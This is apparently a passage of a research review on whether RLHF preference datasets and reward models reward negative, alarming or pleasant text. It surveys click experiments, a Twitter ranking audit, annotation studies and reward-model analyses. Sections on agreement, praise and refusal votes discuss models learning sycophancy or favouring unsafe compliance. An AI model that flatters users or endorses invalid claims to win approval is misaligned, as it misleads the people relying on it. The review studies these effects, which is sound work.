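Trussler and Soroka (2013), in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, a conference paper published in a journal the following year, compared the same people's behaviour and opinions. They told just over 100 students at McGill University that the experiment would track their eye movements, and that they first had to read some news to calibrate the equipment. There was no eye tracker, and the researchers instead recorded which stories the students opened from a page of 30 headlines about Canadian politics. The headlines were drawn at random from 50 that coders had rated from negative to positive. The students then watched two videos, to keep up the pretence, and answered a survey about political news.

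The paper reports that students opened 10.5% of the negative stories and 8.5% of the positive ones. By its own counts, the gap is smaller, because the negative figure is 9.5% (141 of 1,483). Students opened neutral stories most often, at 11% by the same counts. After adjustment for a story's place on the page and the time available, a one-point increase in positivity, on a scale from −1 to +1, lowered the odds of opening it by 13%, but this was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Conflict did not attract these readers, who opened 7.6% of the stories that treated politics as a contest and 10.5% of those about policy.

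The survey asked whether the media were "too negative and cynical about politicians and politics". Students who agreed were no less likely to have opened negative stories, and Trussler and Soroka conclude that people choose negative news whatever they say they want. The data only weakly support this conclusion. The margin of error runs from roughly half to double the estimated odds ratio, so the study could easily have missed a real link between opinion and behaviour. The question was also about the media in general, so a student could think political coverage too cynical and still want to read about the voter-suppression scandal on that day's page.

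The study is therefore a reason not to infer people's opinions from their clicks, but it is poor evidence of how much the two differ. Researchers could compare them better by asking people for their opinions of the same texts they had the chance to click on.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each user, hiding them in the process. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

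The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, which included replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for two minutes. Furious and admiring replies both counted as engagement. Both sets of tweets came from the same user's Twitter, so the comparison shows what the algorithm added to the user's own choice of whom to follow. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| What users reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
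|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, then, users slightly preferred the angrier selection. But the algorithm's political tweets were angrier still (+0.75), and users wanted them less than the recent ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, even though it showed political content that users said they didn't want.

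Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each user had read by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. These ratings are the closest match in this research to preference labels, because users were giving a considered judgment of text they had read.

Re-ranking by considered judgment reduced attacks on the reader's own political side but left attacks on the other side about as common as before. An annotator comparing two answers about a politician they despise might likewise pick the harsher one even after careful thought.

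The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis, and the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for re-ranking. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They were saying what they wanted in their own feeds, whereas an annotator often judges an answer to someone else's question.

### How annotation differs from browsing

People decide whether to click on a headline before they read the story, so a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. An annotator comparing two answers has both in full, so curiosity about what comes next can't favour the dramatic one. The annotator also reads the calm answer, even if it wouldn't have attracted a click. Any part of a negative headline's appeal that comes from promising a story is therefore missing from this comparison.

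Annotators also follow written rules, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as intricate documents that detail priorities and difficult cases. If the rules rank accuracy and helpfulness first, a taste for drama can decide only the pairs in which both responses are about equally accurate and helpful, though there may be many such pairs. Lambert also observes that the criteria developers write down miss some human biases, such as a liking for flattery. A mild preference for urgent prose could be another.

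Annotators also read for a specific purpose, which is to decide whether a reply would serve the person who asked. The experiments on readers' goals described earlier suggest that this purpose could make negative language a drawback rather than an attraction.

Ordinary users who rate replies in a chat application fall somewhere in between. They have read the reply, but they follow no guidelines and are rating answers to their own questions.

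These differences make clicks a weak basis for predicting labels. The Upworthy effect was small, and it came from a setting with almost none of the defining features of annotation. Supporting Premise 2 requires a mechanism that affects people who have read both answers and are trying to pick the better one.

### Routes from attention to endorsement

One such mechanism is that readers take negative content to be more informative. In Trussler and Soroka's experiment, Canadian students opened negative stories about Canadian politics about 50% more often than positive ones, while the non-Canadians, about a third of the students, opened both equally often. Trussler and Soroka reason that if negative stories were just more entertaining, both groups would have preferred them, so the Canadians probably found them more useful because they had a stake in the country's politics. However, the difference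 between the groups was again not statistically significant, and the Canadians may simply have enjoyed bad news about politicians they recognised.

If the explanation is right, it matters more for reward models than evidence from clicks does. Annotators could prefer negative answers while sincerely following instructions to reward informative ones. Often they would be correct, since an answer that names a drug's dangerous side effect is more informative than one that leaves it out. The preference becomes a bias when annotators see information in a text that isn't there, as when "this could destroy your liver" seems more informative to them than "this can cause serious liver damage".

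Readers may also take severity as a sign of expertise, as Boyer and Parren suggested. Most annotators can't check a legal or medical answer line by line, so they have to rely partly on such impressions. An answer that lists the ways a contract could go wrong sounds as if its writer has seen it happen. This effect would raise ratings for warnings, but not for gloomy content or quarrels.

A hurried annotator who decides after two lines is in much the same position as someone scanning headlines. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer disproportionately influences the choice, among the known flaws of preference data. Milli and colleagues cite a theory that cognitive biases have the most influence on fast, intuitive choices. The effect on a dataset depends on how many labels people give this way. Suppose that a tenth of the labels follow Upworthy's odds for one extra negative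 word and that the rest split evenly. The negative answer would then win 50.06% of comparisons. An alarming opening sentence could have a much larger effect than a single word, but careful labels would dilute it in the same proportion.

Fatigue is different, because tired people may just make more mistakes. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews research on active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people label, and concludes that fatigue lowers annotators' performance. It also treats good mood as an advantage, but its figure of 6% more accuracy per point on a ten-point mood scale is an assumption taken from other research.

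Lower accuracy alone doesn't create a preference for calm or alarming answers. If alert annotators prefer the calmer answer 60% of the time, and exhaustion makes a third of their labels random, they still choose the calmer answer about 57% of the time. A preference for alarming answers would shrink in the same way. Fatigue would create a bias only if tired annotators fell back on a common shortcut, such as trusting the more emphatic answer.

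### Choosing the better answer and rejecting the worse one

The wording of the question may affect how much faults count. In Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), people decided a custody case between two parents. Parent A was average or moderately good in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also had minor health problems and traveled a lot for work. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% of participants chose B, and 55% of a separate group chose B when asked which parent should be denied custody.

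If rejecting one parent were the same as choosing the other, the share of people who chose Parent B and the share who rejected Parent B would add up to 100%, but they added up to 119%. Shafir's explanation, the compatibility principle, is that people look for reasons that fit the task. They give more weight to merits when choosing and to faults when rejecting, so an option with many of both tends to be picked in both tasks.

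The question "Which answer is better?" asks annotators to choose an answer rather than reject one. On Shafir's account, choosing should favour an answer with conspicuous strengths and weaknesses, such as a penetrating reply in a bleak tone, over a bland one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent the difference between choosing and rejecting. In the custody case, 64% of the people asked to award custody chose B, which implies that B scores 0.58 higher than A. Only 45% of those asked to deny custody left B with it, which implies that B scores 0.20 lower. Two reward models trained on the same population's views would therefore rank the parents in opposite orders if one set of annotators chose and the other rejected.

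This still isn't a preference for negative text. A fault in Shafir's sense is whatever the judge holds against an option. If annotators see a bleak tone as a fault, asking them for the better answer makes them penalize the tone less, but doesn't make them like it. A useful warning is a merit, so the question would help an answer that contains one.

The finding is disputed. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. Two problems, both about lotteries, gave the original result, two gave the opposite, and four showed no effect. The average effect was close to zero. In the custody problem, the shares of people choosing B and rejecting B added up to 102%. A large international project tested the same problem in 2018 and found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing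 versus rejecting*, a record of attempts to repeat the study.

In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that the descriptions were out of date. New ratings showed that people now saw average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child as clearly good, so Parent A was no longer neutral. With updated descriptions, B's shares added up to 128% in one version and 119% in another, each with more than 550 participants. This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but it covers only one of the eight problems. An effect that depends on such careful balancing may also be rare among pairs of answers that nobody has balanced.

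Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for a rival account, the accentuation hypothesis, which holds that people feel a greater need to justify choosing something than rejecting it, and so give more weight to all the differences between options when they choose. Asking "Which is better?" would then widen any existing gap between two answers. If annotators mildly dislike an alarming answer, the compatibility account predicts that this question reduces the penalty, while the accentuation account predicts that it increases it. A developer could test this by asking half of the annotators which answer is better and the other half which is worse, on the same pairs.

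### Distressing work and shared shifts in preference

Fatigue adds errors that tend to cancel out, but some working conditions might push many annotators' judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calls this a rater state shift, a systematic and lasting change in an annotator's emotional state or attention caused by working conditions. Some annotators may label violent or abusive material for safety teams and still feel the strain when they do preference labeling. Others may see distressing material in the preference task itself, where prompts can describe abuse or suicide.

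Their model of the effect is simple. Let p be the chance that an unaffected annotator prefers one answer to another, f the share of labels from affected annotators, and δ the change in their preference. The whole dataset then shows a preference of

p + f · δ

If a fifth of the labels come from affected annotators and their preference shifts by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fitted this split exactly would learn a score gap of 0.12. With a penalty strength β of 0.05, ideal tuning would then multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 11. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the one-fifth share (f) and the 15-point shift (δ) only as illustrations.

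Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, since f and δ stay the same. It might not make the estimate much more precise either, because each extra person adds less information when people in a group tend to answer alike. The standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators give as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

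Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict a shift away from drama. They expect strained annotators to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally and postpone practical advice. This preference would make answers to prompts about grief or loneliness warmer, and it should change little on factual questions. The hypothesis is therefore closer to the idea that annotators reward pleasant text than to the worry about inherited negativity. However, they also expect annotators to reward replies that mirror the user's emotion, and a reply that mirrors despair contains words such as "unbearable" and "alone". A program that counts negative words would score such a reply as darker, even if the user found it comforting.

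No data yet support the hypothesis. The paper proposes an audit but reports no results. The evidence it cites of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and there is no public figure for how many moderators also compare chatbot answers. Evidence that the work distresses people also doesn't show that distress changes which answer they prefer.

The planned pilot would not close that gap. It would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the newly generated answers for the preference-tuning stage, so the pilot could show a change in style after tuning but not the effect of any human annotator's distress.

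The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Testing this on real annotation work would require records of who labelled what, in which order and after what other assignments, and companies keep those records private. An experiment could instead randomly assign annotators to neutral or distressing material and then give both groups the same preference pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such studies, with ethical review because the procedure could harm people who have already been through trauma.

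## What human preference datasets reward

The annotators' choices are public for several large preference datasets, so researchers don't have to infer them from clicks or laboratory reactions. They can check how often the two answers in a pair differ in tone, and which one annotators chose when they did. Most of the results count against premise 3. Recruited annotators tended to choose neutral or optimistic answers, and openly hostile or inflammatory answers were rare in the pairs they saw. The main exceptions come from Reddit and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors put a question to two AI models and vote for the better reply.

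### Measurable and expressed preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a preference dataset's measurable preferences (the features on which the two answers in a pair differ) from its expressed preferences (the features that predict which answer the annotator chose). A preference for drama can therefore be measured only in pairs where one answer is more dramatic than the other.

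The preferences a dataset can measure depend largely on how its developers generated the answers. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ in style, in tone and in whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt under instructions to reflect diverse values. Those answers sound similar but differ in substance, for example in how optimistic or critical they are. The same annotators could therefore appear to have different preferences in the two datasets.

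In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often paired answers differ in 40 traits. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether the answers in each pair differed in a trait and, if so, which showed more of it. The pairs came from PRISM, 10,000 LMArena votes and MultiPref, which has labels from both experts and crowdworkers. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of pairs that differ in the trait. The second is how often people chose the answer with more of it, converted from the paper's agreement scores.

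| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 13%, 70% | 12%, 58% | 22%, 64% |
| Expressed emotion | 10%, 72% | 11%, 58% | 15%, 50% |
| Praise for the user's question | 14%, 74% | 17%, 57% | 7%, 58% |
| Offensiveness | 1%, 15% | 1%, 87% | 2%, 29% |

Paired answers differ in optimism often enough to measure a preference, and people favoured the more optimistic answer in all three datasets. The answers rarely differ in offensiveness, and even more rarely in whether they reinforce the user's anger. That last difference appears in fewer than one pair in a hundred in MultiPref and LMArena, and about one in a hundred in PRISM. With 100 such pairs, the margin of error on the share of wins is about ten percentage points either way, so a 55% preference for the answer that reinforces anger couldn't be distinguished from no preference.

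On LMArena, voters chose the more offensive answer in 87% of 70 pairs, out of 10,000 in total. This is the most striking support for premise 3 in these data, but many of these users may have asked for offensive material and voted for the model that supplied it.

Findeis and colleagues did not control for length in these comparisons. MultiPref's annotators chose the wordier answer about two-thirds of the time, and longer answers have more room for emotion and praise, so a preference for length may explain part of the apparent preference for warmth. The list of traits also has no entry for alarm or drama, and "expressed emotion" covers both positive and negative emotion.

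### How Movva and colleagues analysed the labels

Movva and colleagues had an algorithm find the differences between answers in seven datasets, which can reveal preferences that nobody would think to include in a list of traits written in advance. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because the labels for those prompts would mostly reflect which answer was correct.

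They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret any single number in it.

They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Each one had 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of something and negative when answer B does.

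To find out what each feature measured, the researchers showed a language model five pairs of answers with large values of that feature and asked for a short description of the difference. A second model, given only the description, judged which answer fitted it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers discarded the feature if these judgments did not correlate significantly with its values.

Only the last step uses the annotators' labels. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

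P(A chosen) = sigmoid(c + b · z + d · ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and c, b and d are estimated from the data. The ℓ term matters because annotators often favour longer answers, so without it any feature common in long answers would look popular.

Each effect is the change in answer A's win rate from pairs where answer B has more of the feature to pairs where A does, at equal length. Because the order of the answers was shuffled, a change of +12 points means that answers with more of the feature win about 56% of the time. The corresponding gap in reward score is about 0.24, roughly ten times the gap implied by one negative word in an Upworthy headline, although these features describe whole answers, not single words.

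### Win rates for tone, criticism and caution

The table below lists the features most relevant to negativity and drama. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF is another dataset about safety. The Reddit data pair two human-written comments on the same post, and the winner is the one with at least twice as many upvotes as the other, so these preferences come from Reddit users' votes rather than from annotators.

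| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits social and systemic critique | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 10% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 | 11% |
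| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | No expression of emotion or moral judgment | −5 | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Emotionally charged judgment of the user's behaviour or situation | +2 | 10% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Cautionary and corrective advice | 0 | 11% |
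| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 | 16% |

Three of these results go against a preference for negative or inflammatory text. Annotators favoured optimistic framing in Community Alignment and a neutral tone in PRISM and HH-RLHF. However, HH-RLHF annotators were slightly less likely to choose answers that avoided all emotion and moral judgment. They may have wanted the model to show some disapproval of a cruel request without swearing.

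PRISM's annotators also did not simply prefer bland answers. Answers that asserted firm opinions lost 8 points, but answers that declined to give any view on a controversial topic lost 14. On abortion, annotators favoured answers with substantive information. They seem to have wanted a model that would discuss controversial topics without taking sides.

The analysis isolated something close to warnings only on Reddit, where cautionary and corrective advice had no measurable effect on which comments people preferred. Boyer and Parren suggest that people who mention danger seem more competent, which would predict an advantage for warnings. But the feature combines warnings with corrections, and a reader who dislikes being corrected might vote down a comment even if its warning was useful.

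Because each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues also had a language model check 10,000 pairs per dataset for a common set of traits. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasises harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it. This trait is the study's closest match to negativity as premise 3 describes it. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone was favoured on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the traits compared.

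Whether people reward criticism thus depends on who they are and what they are doing. Reddit voters are joining a public conversation that others started, often among people who enjoy an argument, while Community Alignment annotators are judging replies to a private request. This difference fits the earlier experiments, in which the appeal of negative language depended on readers' goals.

An average could also conceal a minority with the opposite taste. Movva and colleagues tested for this in the Community Alignment dataset, where many annotators labelled enough pairs to estimate their individual preferences. Annotators disagreed most about bulleted lists, which most liked but an estimated 18% did not. A focus on personal emotions and empathy had almost no average effect on preference under this method, and annotators differed very little about it. On average, they strongly preferred answers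 that gave practical suggestions and avoided ethical or systemic critique, but this preference varied more from person to person. If individual preferences follow the bell curve that the analysis assumes, about 4% of annotators would favour the critique.

### What the win rates leave open

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure whether any of these features caused the annotators' choices. They observed which answers people chose but did not rewrite an answer to change one feature and keep the rest. Their regression controls only for length, so accuracy, relevance and clarity could all help explain an apparent preference about tone.

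In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, one of the largest effects in the study, even though three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The pairs suggest that these answers lost because they addressed something the user hadn't asked about, which is a simpler explanation than hostility to the environment. For example, when one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly.

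The apparent preference for optimism could also come from a preference for answers that stay on topic. The Community Alignment answers were generated to express different values, and an answer built around social critique may often have strayed from the request. Suppose annotators don't care about optimism but always choose the answer that stays on topic when only one does. If only the critical answer strays in 12% of the pairs that differ in optimism, and annotators split evenly on the rest, the optimistic answer wins 56% of the time and loses 44%, which accounts for the whole +12 points.

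The feature's description also combines an optimistic manner with the omission of critique. An answer about starting a restaurant could be upbeat and still mention that many restaurants fail, or it could leave out the risks in a neutral tone. The +12 points don't measure how annotators would rate either answer. To find out, researchers would need counterfactual pairs that vary the tone and the critique separately.

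The method may have missed some preferences, because with only 32 features per dataset, a difference that appears in few pairs is unlikely to get its own feature. None of the published descriptions mentions exaggerated danger, which could mean that such answers are rare or that the autoencoder had too few features to represent them. On average, the features capture 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting labels, but only 30% in HH-RLHF.

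Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the task. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. A reward model trained on such labels may learn more about the design of the task than about what people want.

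A reward model can learn to reward a feature that didn't cause annotators' choices. If annotators prefer optimistic answers because those answers stay on topic, the model may learn to score optimism itself more highly, even on prompts where criticism would be on topic and useful.

### Refusals and the relabelling experiment

The strongest single preference on LMArena is against refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had declined a toxic request and the other had usually complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Answers that avoided sexual content lost 14 points, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Voters were therefore favoring some of the content as well as rejecting refusals.

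This is a preference for material that many people would call negative, but it isn't obviously negativity bias, because an answer with a violent scene can be what the user requested. The bias in premise 1 would lead people to favour the darker answer when the request didn't call for it. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had the opposite preference and penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

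Movva and colleagues then tested whether these labels affect reward models by training one on the unmodified LMArena data. They measured how often it chose safe answers on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It chose the safe answer 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its results in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

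Unlike the win rates, this result is causal, because the researchers changed only the labels. Surprisingly few labels were needed, given that the LMArena data came from releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering. A rare kind of pair can have a large effect on a reward model if its labels mostly favor one side. The scarcity of angry or offensive answers is therefore less reassuring, since a few hundred consistent votes for alarming text might be enough to teach a preference for it. A developer could test this the same way, by flipping the labels on the pairs that differ most in alarm and checking whether the reward model's scores for alarming text change.

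### Sentiment in HH-RLHF and on LMArena

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) scored the tone of whole answers in HH-RLHF and compared the scores with people's choices. Chosen answers were slightly more often joyful or loving, and rejected ones slightly more often angry or toxic. The correlation between sentiment and being chosen was only about 0.017, so sentiment accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in people's choices.

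This analysis probably understates the role of tone. It compares all chosen answers with all rejected ones, so large differences in sentiment between topics, such as burglary and birthdays, can hide smaller differences between answers on the same topic. Comparing the two answers within each pair would remove the effect of topic. An example from the paper shows another problem with using a single sentiment score. In response to a user who writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better, the rejected answer begins by expressing pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. The chosen answer says the user may be drinking to cope with stress and could try deep breaths instead. The annotator preferred the less cheerful reply, presumably because it recognised a danger.

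LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort each chatbot's tone, regardless of topic, into five classes from very negative to very positive. The researchers added these classes to a regression that already accounted for the strength of the competing models and for the length and formatting of their answers.

| Tone | Coefficient with length and formatting controlled | Coefficient without those controls |
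|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | +0.001 |

A positive tone makes an answer more likely to be preferred, while a neutral or negative tone makes it less likely. Most of these effects shrink after controlling for length and formatting, so part of the apparent appeal of positive answers comes from their being longer or better formatted. In head-to-head comparisons without any controls, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

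Very negative answers were an exception to the pattern. They beat neutral answers in 54% of comparisons and negative ones in 65%, but lost to both kinds of positive answer. In a copy of the post on the current Arena website, the researchers suggest that some users ask chatbots to roast them and vote for the one that does. They also conclude that people generally prefer emotional expression to dry, factual replies. If so, LMArena's voters like some emotional arousal, which is part of a preference for drama, though they usually want the emotion to be pleasant.

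Another possible explanation, if the published examples of each class are typical, is that negative answers lose partly because they are wrong, and very negative ones do better because bluntness suits a question with a false premise. The "negative" example answers a riddle about how many sisters a girl called Sally has. The chatbot scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail, then says seven when the right answer is one. The "very negative" example responds to a question about when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge, and correctly calls the question nonsense.

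The examples also show that the classes measure the chatbot's attitude to the user. A calm statement that a drug can cause liver failure would count as neutral, and an excited account of a celebrity feud might count as positive. The analysis is therefore good evidence that LMArena's voters dislike dismissive replies, but offers little evidence about how they judge frightening information or stories of conflict.

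### Agreement and praise

In an analysis cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This doesn't show whether people preferred those answers because they pleased the user or because they were accurate, since users are often right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that separation. They took up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. On a test set of 99 examples, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts 92.9% of the time.

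Their main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
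| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in every dataset. When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and LMArena and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference is modest, and much of it is for answers that agree with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

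LMArena's voters were again the exception. They favoured agreement most when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, and about twice as strongly when the stakes were high as when they were low. An unwelcome warning is most useful when the stakes are high, so a reward model trained on these votes would learn to penalise some warranted alarm. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured agreement when the stakes were low but hardly at all when they were high.

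Shapira and colleagues suggest that this preference arises partly because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. This would fit LMArena, where users judge replies to their own questions. But Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, and they hardly favoured agreement, so differences in the instructions, the annotators or the answers must matter too.

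In all three datasets from Findeis and colleagues, people also chose answers that complimented their question more often than answers that didn't. The margin was wide in MultiPref and narrow in the other two. Length could explain part of the difference, as it could for the other traits in that analysis.

These results support the rival hypothesis that annotators reward what pleases the user, but agreement isn't always pleasant. If a user writes that their headache must be a brain tumour, or that a colleague is plotting against them, an answer that agrees is alarming. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded whether an answer endorsed the user's claim, not whether the claim was hopeful or frightening, so their averages can't rule out a bias toward matching the user's mood.

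## How reward models score positive and negative text

Annotators in most of the public datasets favoured positive or neutral answers, but a reward model may not learn exactly the average preference in its labels. Researchers can check this directly, because a reward model scores any text they give it. The first half of premise 4 is that negative or dramatic answers get higher scores. In most measurements, positive answers score higher than negative ones, except when a question asks for something bad. Researchers have tested emotional intensity and conflict much less.

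### The sentiment imprint in HH-RLHF

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored all 160,800 pairs in their copy of HH-RLHF with two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Both are versions of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant trained the earlier one on three other datasets, which cover answering questions, summarising posts and following instructions, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF.

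GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, labelled every answer for 19 features. These included whether it was helpful, harmless, eloquent or insulting, and whether its sentiment was negative, neutral or positive. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression:

score = α + β₁ · (feature 1) + β₂ · (feature 2) + … + error

Each pair of answers has its own α, which absorbs everything the two share, including the topic, so a grim subject can't count against an answer. The coefficient β, called the "feature imprint", is how many points higher an answer with the feature scores than one without it, if their other labels are the same. An appendix to the preprint *SEAL* (2024) lists the estimates.

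| Feature | Imprint before training on HH-RLHF | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Sentiment, one step more positive | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Contains an insult | No clear effect | −0.24 |
| Coherent | +0.23 | −0.38 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.77 gives a positive answer a 68% chance of being preferred to a neutral one. Against a negative answer, the gap is twice as large and the chance is about 82%. Insults have their own coefficient, so the effect of sentiment isn't just a penalty for rudeness. Most of the effect was present before the model was trained on HH-RLHF, which suggests that dataset isn't its main source.

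The last row of the table is a reason for caution. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87% of the chosen answers coherent and 80% of the rejected ones, so annotators favoured coherent answers, yet coherence has a negative imprint after training. The most likely explanation is that the features overlap, so the regression can't cleanly separate coherence from helpfulness or eloquence. Sentiment could overlap with other features too. It could also be confounded with length, which is not among the features, because a longer answer has more room for friendly remarks.

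The sentiment labels are also unreliable. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models relabel 1% of the data. Their harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but their sentiment labels were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. "Positive" in this study therefore means labeled positive by GPT-4 Turbo. The reward model is also small and old by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence about the models developers use now.

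### Rewriting the answers

Revel and colleagues also changed the answers and scored them again, which is closer to an experiment. They had Mistral 7B, a small language model, reword a random 1% of the pairs, or about 1,600. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to preserve the meaning and intensity of every sentence, but it sometimes changed the tone anyway. The reward model agreed with the annotators on 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after.

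The researchers then tested whether changes in coherence, eloquence or sentiment predicted that a reward model would switch from agreeing with the annotators to disagreeing. They used only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the chosen answer became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected answer became more positive. Both results are consistent with positive wording raising the score.

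The paper describes the second figure as applying when the *chosen* answer became more positive. This must be a slip, because the coefficient it cites is the one for rejected answers, and the coefficient for chosen answers that became more positive was close to zero. The appendix also gives slightly smaller coefficients, 0.117 and 0.098, which correspond to odds of 1.12 and 1.10.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. A logistic regression on n pairs can't estimate the effect of a yes-or-no feature with a standard error below 4/√n, which is about 0.10 for 1,600 pairs and larger for the smaller number that the researchers kept. The published standard errors are about 0.07. An ordinary linear regression could produce standard errors that small, but its coefficients would be changes in probability. In that case, the chance of a switch rose by about 12 and 10 percentage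 points, which is the same direction of effect but a much larger one than the odds imply.

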